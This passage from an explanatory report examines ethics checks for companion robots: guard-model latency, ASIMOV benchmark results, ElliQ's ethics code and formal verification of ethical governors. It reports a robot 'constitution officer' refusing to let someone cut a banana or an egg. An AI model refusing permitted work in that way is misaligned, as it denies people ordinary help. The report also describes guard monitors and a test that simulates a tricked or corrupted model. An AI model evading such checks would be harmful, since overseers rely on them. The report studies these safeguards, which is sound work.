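|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply | 36 ms | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| After each chunk, while the language model waits | 16 × 36 = 576 ms | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
| After each chunk, while the language model continues | 36 ms | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |

The third method adds so little delay because the guard checks each chunk while the model generates the next one. Generating a chunk takes 200 milliseconds, and the guard finishes long before then, so only the check on the final chunk adds to the total. Checking the whole reply before speaking would keep the widow waiting for more than three seconds. A fast guard that checks chunk by chunk fits within half a second, at least on hardware as fast as SentGuard's. A critic that first writes 100 tokens of reasoning would take two seconds at the same speed.

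Checking every token is harder. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's decision time by the time the language model takes per token. If the result is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token reaches the user. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, so a guard that takes 36 milliseconds to decide would fall behind.

The robot can check its next sentence during the few seconds it takes to say the current one, so mainly the opening words of a reply have to be checked quickly. But it can't take back what the widow has heard the way a chatbot can delete a bad reply from a screen. If a guard interrupts the robot halfway through a reply, she may be left with half a sentence about dying.

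*PGuard* combines a fast check on everything with a slower reasoning guard that examines only what the fast check flags. A robot could say something simple, such as "I'm listening", while the slower guard works. This solves much of the timing problem, but a sentence that the fast check misses never reaches the slower guard.

The half-second limit is also a product decision. A robot could take longer to answer a remark about death than a greeting, as a thoughtful person probably would.

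### Written constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that depend on understanding a situation, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The Google DeepMind team calls a list of such rules in ordinary language a constitution. The developer puts the constitution before the model's prompt, and the model then judges whether an instruction violates it.

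The team generated many of its rules automatically. It took ordinary pictures of homes and offices and used an image model to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then generated good and bad instructions for the scene and a rule against the bad ones. One such rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Other programs merged rules into shorter lists and amended rules by having the language model generate a case in which a rule fails, rewrite the rule to cover that case, and repeat.

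The team's test collection, the ASIMOV benchmark, also draws on injury reports from American emergency departments and on ethical dilemmas, some taken from science fiction. It contains nearly three million actions and instructions, but almost all are unlabelled training material. The evaluation set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of these.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's verdicts matched human ones. In a second, "adversary" mode, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying the constitution. This was meant to imitate a model that someone had corrupted. These are some of the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

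| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

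The main result of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the winning constitution scored only about four percentage points higher than no constitution, and two lines about a good person scored slightly higher than the winner. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the test, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The large improvement was in adversary mode. A detailed constitution therefore seems most useful when someone has tampered with the model, which is not the main risk in the widow's flat.

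The best constitution is also about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues warn that putting all of it in a prompt slows the model down, which is a problem for a robot that has half a second to reply. The version with 32 rules scores two points lower on average and is 24 times shorter.

The team also tried a "constitution officer" on live video calls. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items. It objected to cutting an egg, too, which it counted as a living thing. The researchers called this a moral judgement on which people disagree.

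Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a separate module that would review both the instructions to the robot's body and its replies to the user. This is the closest thing in their work to an ethics check for a talking robot. They did not build the whole system, but they tested a second model as a checker in seven driving situations, assuming that an attacker had already tricked the first model into giving a dangerous command. With some constitutions, the checker caught all the dangerous commands, but so did a checker with no constitution and a better prompt. They say that no constitution can be perfect and that theirs are not meant for uses requiring safety guarantees.

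A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes its 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with limits on what the robot may do. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model has to identify the danger, rate its severity, and determine whether telling the grandmother would reduce it.

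GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of danger in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the best model scored only 74% at judging how an action would affect safety. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. When the models had to choose objects that a robot could handle within its limits, their choices broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

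Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally did worse, which they call a latency gap. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the danger. A companion robot that must answer quickly, on its own chip, needs this kind of small model. But more reasoning time helped the smaller models, and training a robotics model on only 200 extra examples gave the lowest violation rate of all and halved the length of its reasoning.

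Google DeepMind introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it measures whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe commands, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. That last test would matter to the widow, but neither this announcement nor the accompanying one, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), gives scores for it in the text. Hansen and Xu report that the new model stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. This is sensible for a robot moving boxes, but a companion robot also has to be safe during close contact, such as when someone is holding its hand.

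Google DeepMind does not offer the model as a guarantee either. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare. ASIMOV also concentrates on physical injury. A high score may mean that a robot will keep pills away from a toddler, but it is little evidence that the robot would understand "I don't want to wake up tomorrow".

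### The guidance behind ElliQ

There is written guidance on this kind of relationship for ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint dated 1 August, analyses that guidance. Two of its seven authors work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics: Dor Skuler, the chief executive, and Gili Ilan, the product lead. These roles matter because the paper also discloses that two of the authors wrote or contributed to the documents it analyses.

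The authors used narrative analysis, here a close reading of the documents for what they reveal about their writers' values. The main text was the company's code of ethics, which the authors reproduce and discuss principle by principle. They also drew on a 2024 article by Skuler and an unpublished internal document about ElliQ's persona and character. They did not test the robot or examine its conversations, so the study is evidence of what the company wants ElliQ to do, but not of how often ElliQ does it.

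The code has six principles, which come to this in practice:

- ElliQ must never pass itself off as human, and it reminds a user who seems confused that it is a robot.
- It must act in the user's best interest, and the user's wishes should govern its unprompted suggestions "when possible".
- The company must not exploit the relationship to sell more products or services.
- ElliQ must encourage contact with other people and limit how often it starts an interaction each day.
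- It may share personal data only with the user's explicit and specific permission.
- It should take account of who is in the room, so that it doesn't discuss her medicines in front of a visitor.

Berlinger and colleagues give more detail on some of these principles. A caregiver can suggest a goal, but ElliQ must ask the user about it and may promote it only if she agrees. If she connects ElliQ to her healthcare professionals, they can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. ElliQ can notify a caregiver when she feels unwell. It cannot access her financial data, even if she asks it to.

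The code sets no number for the daily limit on ElliQ's overtures, and it doesn't explain when following the user's wishes stops being "possible". Skuler argued in his article that a code drawn from the team's own dilemmas was better than an internal "ethics police" approving every feature. The team therefore has to interpret the principles as it designs the robot. The company hasn't published the persona document, which sets out what ElliQ would never say or do, so outsiders can't compare it with the robot's behaviour.

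The code has also changed since Skuler drafted the first principles in 2016, before the product existed. The company began selling ElliQ directly to consumers in 2022 and added the principle about benevolence and wellbeing only in 2026. Intuition Robotics' *AI Code of Ethics* gives May 2026 as the date of its latest update.

If the widow told ElliQ that she didn't want to wake up tomorrow, several principles would apply. Her best interest might require calling someone immediately. The rule on data would forbid telling her sister without permission, while the rule on human connection would favour suggesting that she ring her sister herself. The code doesn't rank the principles or mention self-harm or emergencies, so staff have to decide in advance whether danger to her life overrides her privacy, and whether a sentence like hers counts as feeling unwell.

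Berlinger and colleagues discuss guardrails in general terms, but they describe no component that reviews ElliQ's sentences before it speaks them. Some of the protections they describe work without such a component. A robot without access to a bank account can't empty it, however badly it judges a request, which is an example of what Moor calls implicit ethics. Government agencies also examined ElliQ before hosting pilot projects. Berlinger and colleagues point out that products sold directly to consumers are otherwise unlikely to face an institutional AI committee.

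### What makers say their products screen for

Makers' statements about safety mix specific functions with aims and advertising. A function is specific if the maker explains what the product does and when, as UBTech does with the U1's two-hour reminder. Such an explanation doesn't prove that the function works, because most of these descriptions come from the companies.

Chatbot makers disclose more than robot makers about how their products handle self-harm. Besides training its models, OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that violate that training, with stronger protection for minors. Anthropic says it evaluates how its Claude models handle conversations about suicide and that Claude is no substitute for medical care. A robot built on one of these models may inherit some of the model's training, but not necessarily the filters and referrals in the chatbot maker's own app.

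| Concern | Specific functions or limits | What remains vague or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | ChatGPT blocks some replies and refers users to crisis services. | ElliQ's code doesn't mention self-harm, and UBTech hasn't said whether the U1's content limits cover it. |
| Sexual content | Neither ElliQ's code nor UBTech's statements describe a filter. | UBTech says the U1 is not a romantic partner, which is a statement about its purpose. |
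| Medical advice | ElliQ keeps track of medicines and can follow goals set by clinicians. | ElliQ's code has no rule about which medical questions the robot should refuse. |
| Age | UBTech restricts the U1 to adults, and Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18. | An age rule doesn't tell the robot that a child has entered the room. |
| Overuse | The U1 gives a reminder every two hours, ElliQ limits its own overtures, and ChatGPT suggests breaks in very long sessions. | None of these measures prevents the user from continuing. |
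| Physical danger | The U1 can't climb stairs or do housework. | UBTech hasn't described a check on whether a touch is welcome. |

The Free Press Journal reports the U1's physical limits and also says that owners can't freely program new behaviours. Such limits, like ElliQ's lack of access to financial data, work without any judgement by the robot, so they are probably among the more dependable protections in the table.

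Screening a patient is different from screening a robot's reply. *ElliQ Expands into Proactive Care with New AI Health Agent* lists short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, fall-risk assessments, and a "check-engine-light" alert that a clinical assessment may be advisable. These functions collect information about the user but don't check what ElliQ is about to say. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-2, asks about low mood and loss of interest but not about self-harm.

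UBTech's claim that the U1 recognises emotional states with over 90% accuracy should be treated as advertising. Bug's *Novi kineski humanoidni roboti mogu prepoznati vaše raspoloženhe*, an article from a Croatian technology magazine, repeats the figure but does not explain who took part in any test or how their actual feelings were determined. The Free Press Journal adds that the robot offers supportive conversation when a user seems stressed or unhappy. A robot could do that and still fail to distinguish a user who is having a bad day from one who wants to die.

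Skuler has described a more ambitious aim for home robots. He told The Robot Report that a robot should understand when he is arguing with his wife and keep out of the way, or recognise that it is a good moment to step in with a question about the dishes. He presented this as a problem the industry is still trying to solve.

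## What a formal proof about the check establishes

A maker who wants better evidence than a benchmark score can try to prove that the check works. The usual method is model checking, which automatically proves that a stated property holds in every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. Testing covers only a sample of situations, so model checking looks like the most direct way to get a guarantee, provided that the model includes everything that matters to the user.

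### A governor with three acts and two labels

An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose the widow has again told her robot that she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. The planner proposes three acts, always in the same order: say goodnight, ask what she means, or change the subject. Other software labels an act "danger" if it could put her life at risk and "upset" if it could hurt her feelings. An act can have both labels or neither. An ethical governor then picks one act. It gives avoiding danger priority over avoiding upset, and if acts tie, it picks the one listed first.

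Each act has four possible labellings (none, "upset", "danger" or both), so three acts give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The model has one starting state, 64 states in which the labels have arrived and 64 in which the governor has chosen, for a total of 129.

The next step is to state the property. In temporal logic, a notation for what is always or eventually true, the symbol □ means "always":

□ (chosen(x) ∧ danger(x) → danger(goodnight) ∧ danger(ask) ∧ danger(change subject))

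In words, the governor may choose an act with the "danger" label only if all three acts have that label.

Now suppose the programmer has made a plausible mistake, and the governor picks the act with the fewest labels instead of comparing danger first.

| Labels on the three acts | Combinations | Correct choice | Choice by counting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one act has no label | 37 | An act with no label | Correct |
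| Every act has a label, and at least one has only "upset" | 19 | An act with only "upset" | Wrong in 6 combinations |
| Every act has "danger", and at least one has only "danger" | 7 | An act with only "danger" | Correct |
| Every act has both labels | 1 | The first act | Correct |

In one of the six bad combinations, saying goodnight is labeled "danger", asking what she means is labeled "upset", and changing the subject has both labels. Saying goodnight and asking tie with one label each, and the robot chooses goodnight because it comes first in the list. It says goodnight to a woman who may be thinking of suicide, even though asking what she means was not labeled "danger".

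A model checker tests the property in each state and reports the steps that led to any violation. Someone who tried ten random combinations would have a 37% chance of missing this mistake. Once the programmer has corrected the rule, the checker finds no violation in any of the 129 states, which proves the property.

The labels can still be wrong. If the labelling software misses the danger in saying goodnight, it gives that act no label. The corrected governor then chooses the act, which satisfies the property but leaves the widow no safer.

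### The proof about the robot and the hole

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applies model checking to Winfield's consequence engine, which steers people away from a hole. The researchers first had to rewrite the engine, because their model checker worked on Java programs and the e-puck robot's program was in Python. They also replaced its weighted sum with a strict order of priority. The new engine first selects the actions best for the humans, then keeps those that are best for the robot.

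Their first model placed the robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It could not confirm that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human in danger. The researchers proved the narrower claim that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

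A second tool calculated probabilities for the same model. One human never fell in, while the other fell in 71.9% of the time, because the robot began by moving to a far corner near its destination. The physical e-puck had often saved neither human stand-in, which cannot happen in the model. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the model's coarse grid.

They then checked the engine alone, without a grid. It had to choose among four unnamed actions, each with any mix of four predicted outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no predictions and 65,536 combinations. The model checker proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. The engine's priorities therefore work as intended, whatever the simulator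 predicts.

The researchers acknowledge that the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless step leads to a position where every further step is harmful. It also rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. They consider this too simple for many situations, especially in homes, where a resident's privacy can conflict with a duty to report a problem.

### What it means for a robot to "know"

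The same paper describes an earlier proof with a more impressive conclusion: an agent controlling an autonomous vehicle "never executes a plan that it knows is 'unethical'" unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it picks the least unethical one. That proof is about a different program from the consequence engine.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a related test with an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its designers ranked harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, under power lines or in a field with people in it. The model checker went through every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field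 was available.

The weak point is the word "knows". Dennis and Fisher explained in their 2018 survey that a separate planning system gives the agent its plans and notes which principles each plan would violate. The agent "knows" that a plan is unethical if the plan comes with such a note. If the planning system overlooks a group of walkers, the aircraft can land among them without contradicting the proof. Unlike ordinary knowledge, this "knowledge" can be false. The agent can also behave exactly as proved while missing something we might blame a person for failing to find out. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) wrote more carefully in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

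This difference is serious for a companion robot. If the robot mistakes the widow's remark for a complaint about getting up early and wishes her goodnight, it has done nothing it "knows" to be harmful, so it still satisfies the property. A robot that recognised no harm at all would always satisfy it.

### Every combination of labels

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used the method in a governor that controlled a real Nao humanoid robot. A second Nao stood in for the human. They chose Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as the test code because the laws are familiar and simple, and did not claim that they were adequate. The governor simulated each task that the robot's ordinary controller proposed and compared the results law by law. If every proposal would let the human get too close to danger, a planner added new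 tasks, such as having the robot walk into the human's path.

For the proof, the team isolated the part of the governor that makes the decision. A program replaced the simulator and sensors and supplied every possible result of the comparisons. For each pair of tasks and each law, the first task could be better, the second could be better, or neither. The team used a model checker to prove, for instance, that the governor chooses the task that is more dangerous for the robot only if the alternative is worse for the human or worse at obeying an order.

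With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. The program was supplying impossible results, in which the first task was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. The governor then had no best task and chose nothing. Once the team had ruled out these circular results, the model with three tasks had 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two, and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours.

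In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues justify the new assumption with facts about space. If one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, the first must be closer than the third. Kindness may not follow this rule. A guard model that compares replies in pairs could easily rate the first kinder than the second, the second kinder than the third, and the third kinder than the first. A companion robot using the same decision rule would then say nothing.

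The proof also covered fewer tasks than the robot had to choose from. In the rescue experiments, the governor compared five tasks, two from the controller and three from the planner, but the largest model checked had only three tasks. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three. The result probably extends to five, since the governor compares tasks in pairs, but the model checking did not establish this.

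Dennis and Fisher returned to this work in 2024 and stressed that they had verified the governor but not validated its values. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation establishes that the specification is the right one. Their example is a smart home that must evacuate its residents from a fire in the dark. The house follows a version of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Its designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and the residents' safety a value of +10. Switching on the lights was a necessary step in the escape, so the rule forbade it as a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

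The smart home applied its principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve the design would have missed the problem. They therefore recommend also checking how the house behaves in specific scenarios, such as whether it always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. Such a check can expose a bad specification, but only in scenarios that someone has thought of.

### What the proof assumes

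All these proofs assume that the labels are correct, but most of what can go wrong in the widow's flat happens before the governor receives the labels.

A formal proof about the check also depends on the model matching the program and its surroundings. Bremner and colleagues concluded from the 2015 work that it is hard to extract an accurate model from a Python program when the ethical reasoning is intertwined with the rest of the code. They therefore wrote a library that separates the two and translates the ethical part automatically. Their proof was still about a translation, so they recommend a model checker that works directly on Python.

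The proof also assumes that the software stays the same. It applies to one version of the program, but companion robots can receive updates for years. A new rule or a fourth candidate act would require a new proof, and the step from two tasks to three shows how much work that can take. A governor that adapts to its owner would change even without an update from the maker. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alarm if the owner's preferences had led it away from ordinary ethics. The proof also no longer applies if someone deliberately tampers with the software.

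The last assumption is that every act passes through the check, which is the fourth of the five conditions, full coverage. This is automatic in the models because the simulated robot has no other way to act, but a real robot usually does. Bremner and colleagues placed their governor above the software that controls individual movements. The governor approved a task such as walking to an object, and the lower software worked out the steps and stopped the robot half a metre from an obstacle.

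### Smiles, touch, tone and silence

In a companion robot, those lower levels produce much of what the user notices. The U1's fast system is meant to react within half a second, while Bremner and colleagues' governor reviewed its options about once a second, so a smile could appear and fade between two reviews. If the widow says a friend has died, that smile may hurt her more than anything the robot says afterwards.

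Touch has a similar problem. A governor can approve "lay a hand on her arm", but the robot arm's controller determines how hard the hand presses and how quickly it lets go. If she pulls away, the controller has to react at once. The robot's tone of voice may also go unchecked. "Of course you can ring your sister" can sound encouraging or reproachful, but a check on the text happens before software turns it into speech.

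Silence is the hardest case because the governor has nothing to review when the planner proposes nothing. Bremner and colleagues recognised the general problem and argued that a robot must be able to act on its own initiative to prevent harm. Their planner adds tasks when the existing ones are unsafe, and Winfield's consequence engine scored standing still alongside the robot's other actions. A companion robot could likewise treat silence as a candidate act with its own labels. Its maker would also need to decide how often the governor should review the silence, because a tactful two-second pause may become cruel if it lasts twenty seconds.

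A maker could send every command for the motors and the loudspeaker through a single gate and prove that no other connection exists. Such a proof seems feasible because it concerns the structure of the software, not the meaning of the robot's acts. But the gate would delay every reflex. To avoid the delay, the maker could approve a short list of reflexes in advance. This works for a blink but not for a smile, because whether a smile is appropriate depends on the conversation. A robot limited to reflexes that are acceptable everywhere would be safer but probably less lifelike, a difficult trade-off for a company that sells lifelike robots.

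### The argument from undecidability

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, does not rule out proofs about a particular robot's behaviour. It shows that if some programs have a certain property of what they compute and others lack it, no general procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

The theorem builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If it would, D runs forever; if it wouldn't, D stops. When given its own code, D therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

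*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof of Rice's theorem. A procedure that could detect a non-trivial behavioral property in every program would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist. The same reasoning applies to robots. For any program P, one could build a robot that runs P silently, then says something cruel if P stops. A verifier that could tell whether any given robot would ever be cruel could therefore tell whether P stops. No program can do that for every P, so no such verifier can exist.

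*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns the halting problem into a moral dilemma. A villain who claims to have reformed has written the software for a railway switch. A robot guard receives the complete code and must release the villain if the software is sound, or hold her if it could ever send a train towards people working on the track. One choice is clearly right, and the guard has all the information, yet no algorithm can find the right choice in every such case. This holds even if the software always finishes quickly, because any of infinitely many inputs might trigger the fatal instruction.

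This argument is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must work for every possible program. A robot's maker needs a proof about only one program and can write that program so that a proof is possible. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can settle the halting problem for some programs and that their dilemmas may be rare or artificial. They recommend that regulators require makers to submit a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) goes further and disputes that Rice's theorem settles in general whether traits such as being moral are decidable.

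The governor with three acts is easy to verify because it has 64 possible inputs and always stops. The model checker can go through every input, so undecidability is not an obstacle for a small finite governor like this one.

This reply might also apply to the language model that the governor supervises, since that is also one particular program on a finite computer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that a neural network with a fixed input of L bits has 2^L possible inputs, which someone could in principle test one by one. They argue more broadly that if a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable, but the railway example shows that this also requires a limit on the length of the input.

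Even with such a limit, there are far too many inputs to test one by one. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that reads only 100 tokens at a time has 10^500 possible inputs, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can sometimes avoid testing inputs individually by dividing them into regions where the network behaves simply, as Melo and colleagues suggest, but nobody has done this for the full behaviour of a large language model.

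The other problem is stating the property exactly, which a faster computer would not solve. "Is unkind to a lonely woman" is not an exact property in the way that "has the label 'danger'" is. To check the model's replies, the verifier would need a judge that gives the right verdict on each one. Melo and colleagues assume that such a judge exists and regard defining one as the main practical difficulty.

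Their practical proposal is to leave the language model unverified and filter its output. If the judge rejects a reply, the system substitutes one that the judge accepts. A maker could prove that this ethics check stops every rejected reply from reaching the user, but the proof would hold even if the judge made very poor decisions. The system also needs an acceptable substitute for every situation, and "I'm listening" would be inadequate if the user were choking.

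The 2026 governor for robot arms has much the same structure. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut list formal compliance conditions among their contributions, but their method consists of a trained classifier and a threshold. It would be easy to prove that the arm never carries out a task whose risk score reaches the threshold. That proof would hold even though the classifier mistakes many problematic descriptions for acceptable ones.

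Monitoring the robot in use could catch some failures that a proof does not cover. Bremner and colleagues describe a method for turning a proof's assumptions into a monitor that runs alongside the finished system and responds when an assumption fails. In a talking robot, such a monitor could detect that a sentence had reached the loudspeaker without a verdict, or that the governor had no best option, and call a person. It could detect a wrong label only if it had a more accurate way of labelling acts than the check has.

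## Whether moral norms can be written so that a robot can apply them

A formal proof takes the check's norms as given, so the first of the five conditions is that somebody can state them in a form the robot can apply. This is easy for a norm such as not serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them, but much harder for questions on which experienced carers disagree.

### "When will he be home?"

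In an invented example, Joan is 84, has dementia and lives in a care home. Her husband, Peter, died six years ago. Around five most afternoons, she asks the companion robot in her room when he will be home.

Honesty would require the robot to tell her that Peter is dead. This treats her as an adult entitled to know about her own life. But she may hear the news as if for the first time, forget it overnight and ask again the next day, so a robot that always told the truth might make her grieve anew every afternoon.

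A robot that puts comfort first would say "He'll be back soon", which may calm Joan or keep her waiting at the window. Carers often try something in between, such as "You're thinking about Peter. How did you two meet?" That isn't a lie, but it leaves her false belief in place and works only if she doesn't notice that they haven't answered her question. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, reports general agreement that robots should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them about being machines. She adds that people may accept a deception that benefits the deceived person and betrays no trust. People would disagree about whether a false answer about Peter betrays Joan's trust.

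Before her illness, Joan may have told a friend that she never wanted anyone to lie to her, or that she would rather not know. The robot can follow such a wish only if someone recorded it, and Joan could not have known at the time what these afternoons would be like.

Joan's family may not agree. Perhaps her son can't bear to hear anyone pretend that his father is alive, while her daughter plays along on every visit. The care home wants the robot to give the same answer as the staff and to report any distress. It also wants a quiet corridor at teatime, partly for Joan's benefit and partly for its own.

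Official guidance doesn't settle the matter. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) collects British guidance on the dignity of people in care, which includes treating them with compassion and letting them choose their support. Compassion might mean giving Joan the comforting answer, while respecting her choice might mean telling her the truth, if she once asked for it.

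### Norms on which people disagree

Joan's question leads to an argument from disagreement:

1. An ethics check must permit or stop each answer that the robot might give.
2. Reasonable people disagree about which answers are acceptable, and they have no agreed method for settling the matter.
3. Anyone who writes rules that cover Joan's question therefore takes a side.
4. People on the other side have no reason to accept that a robot following those rules behaves acceptably.

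In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher found no consensus on the nature of morality, on which values matter most or on how to choose between competing rules in a particular context. Without an agreed framework, they wrote, a program that weighs moral features can at best be right most of the time. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) reports that the philosopher Ryan Tonkens went further and considered the whole project moot.

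Tonkens' conclusion is too strong, because people can write a usable rule without agreeing on it. "Never say that a dead person is alive" is easy to apply, even if Joan's daughter disagrees with it. But when people disagree about a rule, the guarantee means only that the robot would behave acceptably by the standards of whoever wrote it, which is less than a family might expect.

Reiter, Norman and colleagues explain in *Artificial Moral Agents* that the philosophers Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply that people disagree about human moral decisions too. Formosa and Ryan think this disagreement makes a moral machine harder to build but not impossible. A care home hires nurses without first settling the foundations of ethics. But a nurse can change her approach when she sees Joan's face, and her decision affects only the people she looks after, while a maker's rule may determine how robots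 respond in thousands of bedrooms.

Designers can avoid taking sides by limiting the check to norms that nearly everyone accepts, such as that the robot must not threaten Joan, mock her or encourage her to go out in the dark to look for Peter. Susan and Michael Anderson, whose GenEth program learns from cases on which ethicists agree, recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics. They make this point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which several researchers answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

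A check limited to agreed norms cannot settle the hard cases. If it passes every draft that breaks no agreed norm, the language model's training and instructions determine what Joan hears, and she might hear "soon" on Monday and "he died" on Tuesday. If it blocks every draft about Peter, she gets no answer. The robot could fetch a carer instead, which is probably the best default in a well-staffed home, but in a private flat at night there may be nobody to fetch.

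A maker who limits the check to widely shared norms can satisfy the first condition, but the check can then ensure at most that the robot breaks none of those norms. Joan's family still wouldn't know how the robot will answer her.

### Details that no list foresees

Even if Joan's family, her care home and her recorded wishes all favour comfort, the robot's designers still have to decide what counts as comforting her on a given day. Telling her that Peter will be back soon might be kind when she is lonely, but it would be dangerous if she had her coat on and was about to meet his bus. It would be wrong if a visitor wanted her to sign away the house and she was waiting for Peter's advice, or if she had just asked, in a clear moment, to be told the truth about whether Peter was dead.

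Moral particularism, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended at length, holds that a fact can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another. Good moral judgement, on this view, does not consist in applying general principles. For an ethics check, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a fact supports an answer depends on the other facts of the situation.
2. The facts that can make such a difference are too many and too varied for anyone to list.
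3. A check that applies written rules can use only the facts on its list.
4. It will therefore sometimes permit the wrong act or stop the right one, even where everyone agrees which is which.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a couple who have been drinking at home. An argument turns violent and the woman runs to her car to escape, but the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. Nearly everyone accepts the rule against drunk driving, and many would make an exception here, but the device has no information about the violence.

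In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language, and points out that they also know when they may break those norms. He thinks robots have an easier task because each will have a limited role. A robot in a home for older people has to learn how to behave there but doesn't need to learn the norms of a kindergarten.

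This is a good answer for a robot that carries trays but a weaker one for a companion, because conversation isn't a narrow task. Joan may talk about her will, her pain or a crime she thinks she has seen, and when her great-grandchildren visit, the robot may face the same situations it would in a kindergarten.

The third premise doesn't apply to a guard model that has learned from examples, because the model doesn't work from a written list. The accuracy of its judgements then has to be tested. Designers who want rules that people can read need another answer to particularism. They usually write the exceptions into the rules with help from people who know the work.

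### One rule about a fall

Townsend and colleagues, mostly at the University of York, proposed a method for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules for a particular machine. Designers and the people affected first identify the relevant principles. They map each principle to something the robot can detect or do, write preliminary rules, look for concerns and conflicts, and add exceptions. Townsend and colleagues call these exceptions "defeaters" and cite Dancy in defining them, so the method already incorporates part of the particularist's argument.

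Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these two uses. One of the rules, in ordinary English, is:

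*When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.*

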